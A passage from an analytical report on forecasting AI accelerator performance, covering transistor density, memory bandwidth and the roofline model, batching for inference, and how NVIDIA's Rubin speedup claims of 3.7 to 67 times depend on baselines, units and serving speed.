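| Step | Transistors | Silicon area | Density | 16-bit compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.6x | 1.0x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| A100 to H100 | 1.5x | 1.0x | 1.5x | 3.2x |
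| H100 to B200 | 2.6x | 2.0x | 1.3x | 2.5x |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.6x | 1.0x | 1.6x | 1.6x |

The last two density figures are approximate because Tirumala and Wong give Blackwell's area only as more than 1,600 mm², and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm². If Rubin's 336 billion transistors include those on the small communication dies, the density of its compute dies is less than 1.6 times Blackwell's.

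Most of the increase in transistor count from the H100 to the B200 came from adding a second die. The count per die also rose, from 80 billion to 104 billion. Much of that rise probably came from a denser layout, since the manufacturing process barely changed.

In three of the four steps, 16-bit compute grew by almost exactly the same factor as the transistor count. The exception is the H100, which has more than three times the A100's compute with 1.5 times the transistors. NVIDIA attributes the gain to 22% more multiprocessors, twice the work per multiprocessor per cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. The H100 also draws 700 W, compared with the A100's 400 W.

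Transistor count was an even worse guide to performance in 2017. According to the table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, the V100 had 1.4 times as many transistors as its predecessor, the P100. Its 16-bit compute was 5.9 times as high because it was the first GPU with tensor cores.

Over these five steps, growth in the transistor count never overstated the 16-bit gain by more than about 3%, and twice it understated the gain by a factor of two or more. Five steps from one vendor are limited evidence, but they suggest using growth in the count as a rough lower bound on the 16-bit gain, and raising the estimate if the vendor announces redesigned arithmetic units or a much higher power limit.

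Rubin's BF16 gain closely matches its increase in transistor count partly by luck. A faster clock supplied part of the gain, and some of the additional transistors went into wider tensor cores that help only FP8 and FP4. A forecast based only on transistor count would have been right about BF16 but would have underestimated Rubin's 3.5-fold NVFP4 gain by more than half.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

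Bill Dally broke down the thousandfold gain behind Huang's law in a keynote at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023. His comparison starts with the K20X of 2012, which managed 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32, and ends with the H100's sparse 8-bit rate of 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends it to the B200's sparse 4-bit rate of 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
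|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Second die | none | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

The instruction factor comes from energy. Before doing any arithmetic, a GPU has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the inputs, which uses about 30 picojoules by Dally's estimate. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy goes to preparation. A tensor-core instruction needs the same 30 picojoules of preparation but does 128 operations for 110 picojoules. Energy per operation falls about 14-fold, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

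This gain can't be repeated. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about an eighth.

Dally estimated the process factor from performance per watt, not from the number of transistors. The spacing between the chip's metal wires, which he considers the measure that matters, shrank slightly less than threefold from the 28 nm process to the 4 nm process. The process names suggest a sevenfold improvement, but he described them in the lecture as somewhat made up.

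Transistor counts grew much more than that. The K40, which uses the same chip design as the K20X, has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 mm², or 13 million per mm². The B200 has about 130 million per mm² on nearly three times the area, so its transistor count is 29 times higher. This is consistent with Dally's breakdown, because many of the additional transistors went into the tensor cores that carry out the complex instructions, and the breakdown counts their contribution under complex instructions. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that shrinking transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5 or 3.

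Other ways of dividing the same total are just as defensible. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credited precision with a factor of only four, because eight bits are a quarter of 32. That left a factor of 100 for architecture. Dally's factor of 16 assumes that each halving of the bits saves three quarters of the energy, which is true of a multiplier but not of a whole chip.

Part of the total gain in speed also comes from larger packages that use more power. Dally said in the lecture that NVIDIA "kind of cheated" by counting two dies as one GPU. According to the 2024 slides, efficiency improved 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so power per GPU rose about fourfold.

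In the 2024 slides, Dally still forecasts another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He does not list new manufacturing processes as a source of that gain.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tried to work out how far chips could improve before transistors stopped shrinking. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Starting with 21 features, the researchers kept two: the number of cores and the process size, which is the length in a process's name, such as 7 nm. The fitted equation, with process size in nanometres, is roughly:

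FLOP/s = 1.17 × 10^10 × cores^0.92 ÷ (process size)^0.40

The number of cores and the process node together explain 95% of the variation in performance (on a logarithmic scale), although the number of cores alone explains 94%. The equation also works reasonably well on the H100, which is not in the dataset. For that chip's 16,896 cores and 4 nm process, it gives about 52 TFLOP/s, compared with the 60 TFLOP/s NVIDIA announced.

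Epoch AI then extended the historical trends in both features until they reached a limit. For process size, it drew many possible limits from a distribution with a floor of 0.7 nm and most of its weight below 3 nm. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by giving each core fewer transistors, so the model also limits how few transistors a core can have. The lowest count in the dataset was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million.

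Across 1,000 simulated runs, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI concluded that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP32.

Later chips are consistent with this forecast when measured in its own unit, which counts FP32 operations on ordinary cores, not tensor cores. The H100 is below the forecast range. If the newer chips keep the H100's 128 FP32 cores per multiprocessor, the B200 reaches about 78 TFLOP/s and Rubin between 125 and 137, depending on the clock. Rubin would then be just inside the range a year before the earliest plateau date. A further sevenfold gain would reach Epoch AI's upper figure.

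The forecast is of little use for predicting AI performance, because AI workloads run almost entirely on tensor cores. In TF32, a reduced-precision substitute for FP32 on tensor cores, the A100 reached 156 TFLOP/s in 2020, which was already within the range before Epoch AI published the forecast. The B200 passed the top of the range, 10^15 FLOP/s, in BF16 in 2024, within about two years of the forecast. Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s is four times the top of the range.

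### How small transistors can get

A transistor uses the voltage on its gate to turn a current on or off. Smaller gates take less energy to switch, and if that energy falls to the level of random thermal motion, the transistor will switch by accident. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk cites an estimate that this will happen at gate lengths of 4 to 5 nm, around 2030. Other materials could lower that limit. Researchers at Tsinghua University have reported a transistor with a 0.34 nm gate, made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but making billions of them on a chip would be much harder than making one in a laboratory.

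Lithography sets another limit, since light cannot print features much smaller than half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the semiconductor industry's roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029. X-rays have a shorter wavelength but scatter electrons, which blurs the pattern.

The weakest step in Epoch AI's model is connecting limits like these to process names. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size is a made-up term, but kept it because it has closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. However, process size tracks density poorly. If the names were real lengths, density would rise with the square of the shrinkage. Going from the K40's 28 nm to the B200's 4 nm would then have increased density 49-fold, nearly five times the real increase. Going from the V100's 12 nm to Rubin's 3 nm would have increased it 16-fold, but the real increase was about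 eightfold.

Measured density would avoid this problem, and figures exist for many manufacturing processes. The effect on the forecast is hard to predict. Part of the gap doesn't matter, because Epoch AI fitted performance directly to the names, so its model already includes the performance gains that came with each new name. But a process called 0.7 nm would not contain transistors of that size, so reaching that name would not mean reaching the physical limit. Density could keep rising for longer than the model allows, in smaller steps than the names imply.

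Density gains also differ between types of circuit. Patel and colleagues point out that the move from 4 nm to 3 nm packs logic much more tightly but barely shrinks SRAM, the memory cells that make up a chip's caches. A chip with large caches therefore gains less from a new process than one that is mostly arithmetic circuits.

### Joined and stacked dies

Epoch AI argued that bigger chips would not change its forecast much. It said the number of cores in its model already reflects growth in die size, because additional cores need space. It also cited Pollack's rule, by which performance grows with the square root of a processor's area, so ten times the area would give only about three times the speed. Blackwell did much better than this rule predicts, as doubling the silicon contributed a factor of two to the B200's 2.5-fold gain in BF16. Pollack's rule describes what happens when designers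 make a single core more complex, but a GPU uses additional area for more parallel cores.

Epoch AI's remaining argument, which still applies to joined dies, was that a larger chip costs more to make, so its performance per dollar stays the same. Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, so a higher transistor count no longer comes with cheaper transistors.

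Epoch AI also left out chips that stack transistors vertically. According to Asterisk, stacking the two types of transistor used in ordinary logic can double density, and processors with two layers, on sale since 2021, have 40% higher density. Intel was aiming for a tenfold improvement by 2030. Stacking would let density rise after transistors stop shrinking, but it also concentrates heat, because heat from the lower layers has to escape through the layers above. For a GPU that already draws up to 2,300 W, cooling could become the limit before density does.

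## What memory bandwidth says about performance

Adding arithmetic units speeds up a chip only if its memory can supply them with data fast enough. Rubin has 3.5 times the B200's dense FP8 compute but only 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so a forecaster needs to know whether compute or bandwidth limits a given workload.

### The roofline model

The roofline model combines two figures from the datasheet with one from the workload:

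attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

Operational intensity is the number of operations a workload does for each byte it moves to or from memory. In the roofline model, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The corner is where intensity equals peak compute divided by bandwidth. For the B200 in FP8, that is 5 PFLOP/s ÷ 8 TB/s, or 625 operations per byte. Below 625, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and above it the arithmetic units do. Rubin's corner in FP8 is at about 910.

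In this model, the speedup from an old chip to a new one lies between the ratio of their bandwidths and the ratio of their peak compute. For FP8 work moving from the B200 to Rubin, the range is 2.4 to 3.5 times. A workload with 750 operations per byte runs at the B200's full 5 PFLOP/s, but memory bandwidth limits it to 14.4 PFLOP/s on Rubin (750 × 19.2 TB/s), a gain of 2.9 times. In BF16 the range is 1.6 to 2.4 times, and memory-limited workloads gain the most.

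### One user at a time

Generating text for one user has very low operational intensity. If a model has 70 billion weights in FP8 and uses all of them for every token, the chip has to read 70 GB per token. A B200 can therefore produce at most 8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB, or 114 tokens per second. Rubin's limit is 274, and it would have been 314 at the 22 TB/s that NVIDIA first announced.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations per token. A B200 can do those in 0.028 milliseconds but takes 8.75 milliseconds to read the weights. The workload does two operations per byte read, while the chip could do 625. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a modelling study from NVIDIA's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) likewise calculate that small batches use at most 1% of a chip's tensor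 compute.

Software can raise these limits. The weights take up about 39 GB in NVFP4, which raises the B200's limit to about 200 tokens per second. Speculative decoding raises it further by using a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the speedup at about three times for generation, but 1.6 to 2 times for whole requests, because the technique doesn't speed up prompt processing.

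### Prompts and training

A chip reads the weights once to process all the tokens in a prompt. With an 8,000-token prompt, the 70-billion-weight model does 16,000 operations per byte of weights, far more than the ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth on any of these chips. Peak compute therefore predicts prompt-processing speed better than memory bandwidth does.

Training also processes long passages at once, so memory bandwidth rarely limits its large matrix multiplications. The links between chips are a more likely limit, and the roofline model can include them as a third term, link bandwidth times operations per byte sent. NVLink bandwidth per GPU rises from 1.8 to 3 TB/s, proportionally less than FP8 compute, so NVLink can carry 0.36 bytes per thousand FP8 operations on the B200 but only 0.17 on Rubin. A training run already limited by NVLink on Blackwell would speed up by about 1.7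 times on Rubin, half of what the FP8 figures suggest.

### Batching

Serving many users at once raises total output because one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them. If the chip had to read only the weights, a B200 running the 70-billion-weight model in FP8 would need a batch of about 310 users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

However, the chip also has to read each user's stored record of the conversation, or cache. Davies and colleagues calculate that a 64,000-token conversation with Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, has a cache of about 16 GB. The caches of 32 such users total 504 GB, more than the weights themselves. The chip reads about 390 GB per token for a single user and about 28 GB per token for a batch of 32, so batching cuts the reading 14-fold instead of 32-fold. Davies and colleagues put the model's intensity at that batch size at 42 operations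 per byte, still far below the B200's corner.

### Models that use part of their weights

When serving many users, mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic per token much more than memory reads. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. For a single user, the hardware reads only about 16 GB per token in a 4-bit format. But different users' tokens need different experts (the parts of the model it switches on and off), and Epoch AI finds that with more than about 100 users, a rack must read nearly all of the model's 500 GB at every step. Each user then adds 64 billion operations per trillion weights read, about 1/31 as many as with a model that uses all its weights for every token. Setting caches aside, the operator needs a batch about 31 times as large to use the arithmetic units equally well.

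A rack makes such batches practical by pooling the memory of 72 GPUs. Epoch AI worked through the case of a GB200 rack, which can read 576 TB/s and so gets through Kimi's weights in 0.87 milliseconds. It assumed prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, and software that uses idle arithmetic units to process the next users' prompts. For a batch of B users, before any speculative decoding, the time in milliseconds is then

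max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is data movement. They are equal at about 870 users. Larger batches don't raise total output any further and slow down each user's answer. With 25,000-token prompts the crossover falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic in the attention step grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Dividing the arithmetic time by 3.5 and the data movement time by 2.4 adapts the formula to Rubin. Rubin's gain is 2.4 times for any batch up to 870 users and climbs to 3.5 times at about 1,640. A vendor can therefore show a larger gain by choosing a large batch, and the number will be correct for that batch.

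### Bytes per operation

Dividing memory bandwidth by peak compute shows how well a chip's memory can feed its arithmetic units. The table gives the bytes each chip can read per thousand dense operations.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| FP8 | none | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| NVFP4 | none | none | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Whether Rubin improves on Blackwell depends on the number format and which Blackwell chip it is compared with. Rubin's ratio of memory bandwidth to compute is 50% higher than the B200's in BF16, because NVIDIA raised bandwidth more than BF16 compute. The ratio is about 31% lower than the B200's in FP8 and NVFP4, and almost the same as the B300's in NVFP4.

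The lower numbers further down the table mostly don't matter, since a weight in FP8 takes up half as many bytes as one in BF16. An H100 can read about 1.7 weights per thousand operations in either format. Rubin can read 2.4 in BF16 but only 1.1 in FP8, which makes its large gains in low-precision compute harder to use in full.

The B200 and B300 have the same memory bandwidth, but the B300 has 1.5 times the NVFP4 compute, so comparing them tests how much the extra compute helps when bandwidth stays fixed. In NVIDIA's own MLPerf inference entries, listed in its *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, GB300 rack systems were 1.26 times as fast as GB200 ones on Llama 3.1 405B and, per GPU, 1.28 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1. A forecast from bandwidth alone would have predicted no gain, and one from compute alone would have predicted 1.5 times the speed. The B300's larger memory probably also helped by allowing bigger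 batches. Results for Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, were less consistent. Four GB300s were 1.4 times as fast as four GB200s, but an eight-GPU B300 server was no faster than a B200 server entered by another company.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as their FLOP/s. The Russian trade site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in a typical AI agent workload, where each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on compute, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips and whether the chip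 supports low-precision formats.

This workload needs a lot of memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the cache again for every token it generates. The chip has little prompt arithmetic to do, since nearly all the context is already in the cache. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a cache of this length would take up about 9 GB per user. Once about 55 users share a rack, reading their caches takes longer than reading the weights, and adding more users brings little further saving.

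Epoch AI then applied the index to its estimates of all the AI chips sold so far. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times over the same period. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they made up about 73% of the agentic capacity but only 50% of the peak compute. Google's Ironwood TPU contributed another 14% of the agentic capacity.

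The index rates a GB300 at eight times an H200, the version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's peak FP8 compute and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, so a roofline model based on those two figures cannot explain the eightfold gain. The rest probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, and from the fast links that join 72 GB300s into one system.

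Such a jump is unlikely to recur with Rubin, which scores about 2.2 times a GB300 on the index. Growth already appears to be slowing. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller factor than the growth of the total stock.

The index accounts for what the hardware could do, but not how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the newer model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled figure. The 4.6-fold growth would be unaffected if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but the true growth was smaller if older chips with more mature software come closer to their modelled speed. The result also applies only to long cached contexts, and short chats would give more weight to compute.

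### Where bandwidth misleads

Some delays stay the same however fast the memory is. Davies and colleagues account for them by adding the time chips spend waiting for one another to the roofline model's time per token, which is the longer of compute time and memory time. They assume three rounds of synchronisation per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips work together. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, that adds 0.36 milliseconds per token, while reading the weights across 128 chips takes only about 0.13 milliseconds. In their model, going from 8 chips to 128 raises total bandwidth 16-fold but makes a single user's answer only about four times as fast.

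Those delays are optimistic assumptions about good hardware. Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5 on NVIDIA GPUs and estimated a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step and an achieved bandwidth of 30% of the peak. At that bandwidth, a GB200 rack needs about 2.9 milliseconds to read Kimi's weights. If the fixed delay stayed the same on Rubin, 2.4 times the bandwidth would shorten a step from 7.9 to 6.2 milliseconds in batches small enough for the caches not to matter, so each user's answer would arrive only 27% faster.

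A kernel is a program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's fit puts kernel efficiency at 65% of peak for compute and 30% for memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time GPUs spend sending data to one another, so it understates how well the memory performs. Without these corrections, the model overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs fivefold on average.

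Some hardware changes speed up kernels without altering either headline figure. Peddie's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* reports that Rubin computes exponentials in 16-bit formats four times as fast as Blackwell. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, so slow exponentials would leave faster tensor cores idle. Software matters at least as much. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X, running AMD's own serving software, beat a GB300 rack running the open-source program vLLM on performance per dollar over part of the latency range, although the two GPUs have the same memory bandwidth. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a venture capital firm's compilation, lists throughput gains on chips with equal FLOP/s, ranging from 1.9 times for more bandwidth to 19 times for better software. Cases selected by an investor are weak evidence for the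 typical size of these effects, but they show how much software can change a result.

Bandwidth is useful only for data that fits in memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that too little memory capacity can leave both a system's arithmetic units and its bandwidth underused, which the roofline model does not account for. Rubin has 288 GB per GPU, the same as the B300. With Kimi K2.6 and 9 GB of cache per conversation, a rack of either chip holds roughly 2,200 conversations, though Rubin can answer them faster. Agents make the capacity limit worse because their caches occupy memory while the agents wait for a tool to finish. Operators can move idle caches to cheaper memory or disk, which SemiAnalysis describes as necessary for long agent sessions, but the transfer speed then becomes another limit.

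A chip with very fast but very small memory must be linked to many others to run a large model. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerators and found that Llama 3.1 70B needs between 2 and 576 of them, depending on the design. Groq's chips, which keep all their data in fast memory on the die, were among the best at generating tokens when the comparison left out communication between chips, but not when it included it.

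Links also explain part of the advantage of Blackwell racks with mixture-of-experts models. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis' tests on the forum SemiWiki, spreading the experts over 72 GPUs makes loading the weights much more efficient. The benefit shrinks when an operator uses tiny batches to give each user very fast answers, a workload that fits within eight GPUs. From the GB300 to Rubin, the index rises by a factor of 2.2, slightly less than memory bandwidth (2.4) and dense NVFP4 compute (2.3). NVLink bandwidth rises by a factor of only 1.7 and memory capacity doesn't increase, so one or both may be limiting performance.

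## Taking apart claims of "up to" ten or thirty times

Judging by its specifications, Rubin should serve models about two to four times as fast as Blackwell. Yet between July and November 2026, NVIDIA, CoreWeave and SemiAnalysis published inference gains for Rubin of 3.7, 5.4, 10, 30 and 67 times. All five figures come from runs on real hardware. They differ because the publishers chose different baselines, models and serving speeds.

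### A checklist for any speedup

Six details determine what a speedup means, and vendors usually put them in a footnote or on a chart's axis:

1. The older product and the date of its software. NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that GB300 racks ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 2.7 times as fast as they had in MLPerf six months earlier, on the same hardware.
2. The model and its number format. NVIDIA measured GB300 racks at up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of eight-GPU H200 servers on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, the gain was about 80 times.
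3. The length of the requests. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts typical chat prompts and answers at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a coding agent's context can reach hundreds of thousands.
4. The interactivity at which the vendor read the ratio. The same two systems can be twofold apart at one speed and fivefold apart at another.
5. The unit. Gains per GPU, per rack, per megawatt and per dollar are four different numbers. Comparing a 72-GPU rack with an eight-GPU server adds a factor of nine before either chip does any work.
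6. The status. A company may have projected the figure or measured it, and a third party may or may not have checked it.

The table applies the checklist to the main claims for Rubin in 2026.

| Gain | Month | Baseline | Test | Tokens per second per user | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | July | GB200, 2025 software | DeepSeek-R1 | about 150 | megawatt | CoreWeave measurement |
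| 5.4x | July | GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | megawatt | SemiAnalysis comparison using CoreWeave's data |
| 30x | August | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX | 160 | megawatt | NVIDIA measurement |
| 67x | September | GB300 | AgentX | 170 | dollar | SemiAnalysis benchmark |
| 3.7x | September | GB300 | Qwen3-VL in MLPerf Inference | limit of 1.5 seconds per query | rack | MLPerf preview entry |
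| 10x | November | GB300 | Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints | 50 | kilowatt | provisional MLPerf entry |

According to Hardwareluxx, NVIDIA made a more modest claim of three times the performance per watt of GB300 at the GTC conference earlier in the year.

### Why the ratio depends on the speed

Larger batches raise total throughput but reduce interactivity. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe this as a tradeoff every inference system must make. Plotting a system's total throughput against interactivity at many batch sizes gives a falling curve. A vendor's speedup is usually the vertical gap between two such curves at one chosen level of interactivity.

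A simple model shows how large that gap can become. Suppose that one step, which gives every user in the batch one token, takes a fixed time *a* plus a further time *b* for each user. With *B* users, each user receives r = 1 / (a + b × B) tokens per second, and the system as a whole produces B × r. Eliminating *B* gives

total throughput = (1 − a × r) / b

Total throughput therefore falls in a straight line as the speed per user rises, and reaches zero at r = 1/a. Take an old system with a = 5 ms and b = 0.1 ms, and a new system that does everything in exactly half the time:

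| Tokens per second per user | Old system, total | New system, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,500 | 17,500 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 |
| 150 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 5 |
| 190 | 500 | 10,500 | 21 |
| 196 | 200 | 10,200 | 51 |

The new system is only twice as fast, but a vendor could truthfully advertise a 51-fold gain by comparing the two at 196 tokens per second, where the old system is serving a single user. Above 200 tokens per second the old system cannot run at all, so the ratio is undefined. Real curves aren't straight, and operators can spread a model over more GPUs to reach higher speeds, but the ratio still grows as the older system approaches its limit.

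Comparing speeds at the same number of users avoids the problem. In the example, the ratio is then exactly two at every batch size. NVIDIA (2026) published both kinds of comparison for its November MLPerf Endpoints results. Across three models, Rubin had 5 to 10 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt, but each user's answer came only 3 to 5 times as fast at the same concurrency (number of requests in progress at once).

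### Rubin's tenfold gain per megawatt

In July 2026, CoreWeave published the first measured inference results for Rubin. It reported that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack running DeepSeek-R1 at a similar speed. Both systems used the main software techniques of the time, including NVFP4, speculative decoding, and separate groups of GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers.

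Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis examined the result the next day. The prompts were 8,000 tokens long, the answers 1,000, and each conversation had a single turn. CoreWeave had used an engineering sample of the rack from Dell, without the network that would link it to other racks. The benchmark counted only output tokens but divided them by the power of all the GPUs, including those that processed prompts. SemiAnalysis had not verified the measurements, but it recalculated its own Blackwell results on the same basis. Rubin's lead in output tokens per megawatt was then roughly:

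| Tokens per second per user | Over GB200 with 2025 software | Over GB300 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3x at low speeds | 2x |
| 150 | 10x | between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | 6x | 4x |
| 300 | GB200 cannot run | 5.4x |
| 350 | GB200 cannot run | GB300 cannot run |

The tenfold gain appears only against the year-old software and only in the middle of the range. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin outperforms the current GB300 by a factor of two to four. The remaining factor of 2.5 to 5 comes from a year of software improvements and the upgrade from GB200 to GB300.

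Even the 5.4-fold gain comes from comparing the systems near GB300's speed limit. SemiAnalysis' introduction describes it as a gain over GB200, but the detailed comparison gives it for GB300, and GB200 cannot reach 300 tokens per second per user. At that speed, Rubin produces about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt, enough for about 320 users, while GB300 produces about 18,000, enough for 60. SemiAnalysis' cost figures imply that each of those 60 users occupies about seven GPUs, which means few operators would sell such a service.

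Ibarra and colleagues see a case for the 2025 baseline, since Rubin's software is also new and comparing two products early in their lives is fair in some ways. They still consider the current baseline more relevant to anyone buying capacity now. They also think the test understated Rubin's advantage. DeepSeek-R1 is small by 2026 standards, and Rubin's extra bandwidth should help more with models of several trillion weights and with long conversations.

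### The same result per GPU, per megawatt and per dollar

Rubin's gains are smaller per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. With July 2026 software on the older chip, Rubin's output tokens are about 1.5 times cheaper than GB200's at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about three times cheaper at 200 to 250. At 300, they are five times cheaper than GB300's. Against GB200 with its 2025 software, Rubin's cost advantage peaks at nearly eight times, at 150 tokens per second per user.

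These costs also give the gain per GPU. A Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200 GPU, so it must produce about 15 times as many tokens per hour to make them eight times cheaper. The same pair of measurements supports a headline of 15, 10 or 8 times, depending on the unit. In its post, CoreWeave treats the first two as almost interchangeable and tells one customer group to expect a "similar jump" per GPU.

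A gain per megawatt also depends on how much power the publisher assigns to each chip. SemiAnalysis' throughput and cost figures imply about 3.4 kW for each Rubin GPU, including cooling and other site power. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site design allows 2.5 kW, and NVIDIA says its power management software can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Rubin's results per megawatt would rise by about a third if the GPUs kept their full speed at 2.5 kW, but the GPUs would probably slow down somewhat.

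### From thirty times to sixty-seven

In August 2026 NVIDIA claimed that Rubin delivered up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 35 times lower cost per token. NVIDIA used SemiAnalysis' AgentX test, the first full version of which came out on 24 August (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The test includes contexts of up to a million tokens, and a system can take more than 95% of the prompt tokens from its cache. NVIDIA ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the Rubin results when NVIDIA published them.

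The 30-fold gain applies at 160 tokens per second per user. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, Blackwell's curve ends below 180 and Rubin's near 280. NVIDIA therefore took its headline ratio close to the older system's maximum speed. In the straight-line model, suppose Rubin is twice as good as GB300 at low speeds and has a limit of 280. If GB300's limit were 175, the ratio at 160 would be 10. If it were 165, the ratio would be 28. A small change in the older system's software could therefore greatly lower or raise the headline figure.

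The cost claim is harder to explain. In SemiAnalysis' July comparison, Rubin's lead per dollar was smaller than its lead per megawatt, but in NVIDIA's August figures it was larger. NVIDIA probably used different cost estimates or took the two maxima at different speeds.

Comparing AgentX figures also requires knowing how the publisher defined speed. Standard interactivity is the number of tokens per second from the first output token to the last, while end-to-end interactivity also counts the wait for the first token. If a 500-token answer starts after two seconds and then arrives at 160 tokens per second, its standard interactivity is 160 but its end-to-end interactivity is only 98.

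The figure grew again in September. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reported that Rubin had up to 67 times GB300's throughput per dollar at 170 tokens per second per user in SemiAnalysis' latest AgentX results. According to Hardwareluxx, NVIDIA's Ian Buck presented the 67-fold gain at an industry conference.

SemiAnalysis also estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin racks would bring in about 39% more revenue a year than the strongest GB300 configuration, and 42% more profit. This gain is far smaller than the gain at 170 tokens per second because an operator would run GB300s at slower speeds, where they are efficient. The revenue estimate depends on SemiAnalysis' assumptions about what customers pay for speed, but it is more useful for forecasting total capacity because it reflects how much more a site can do when its operator uses each system sensibly.

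### Rubin in MLPerf

Rubin made its MLPerf Inference debut in v6.1, published on 16 September 2026, with preview entries on two models. NVIDIA announced "up to 3.7x" GB300's throughput. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the underlying results, but its totals are not directly comparable. GB300 appears to beat Rubin on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, with 2.7 million tokens per second against 1.2 million, because that entry used four racks and Rubin's used one. Dividing each total by its number of GPUs gives Rubin's gain over GB300:

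| Test | Latency limit, DeepSeek-R1 | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Latency limit, Qwen3-VL | Gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | none | 1.75x | none | 1.83x |
| Server | 80 ms per token | 2.32x | 12 s per query | 1.92x |
| Interactive | 15 ms per token | 2.51x | 1.5 s per query | 3.74x |

The gain rises as the latency limit gets tighter, as it does on SemiAnalysis' curves, and the advertised 3.7 is the largest of the six gains. The median is 2.1, close to the 2.2 that Epoch AI's index gives for agentic work. Rubin's maximum power is about 1.6 times GB300's. If both chips ran at their maximum, the median gain per watt would be only 1.3 times, and the offline gain on DeepSeek-R1 would almost disappear. Rubin may have run at its lower power setting, in which case its gain per watt was higher.

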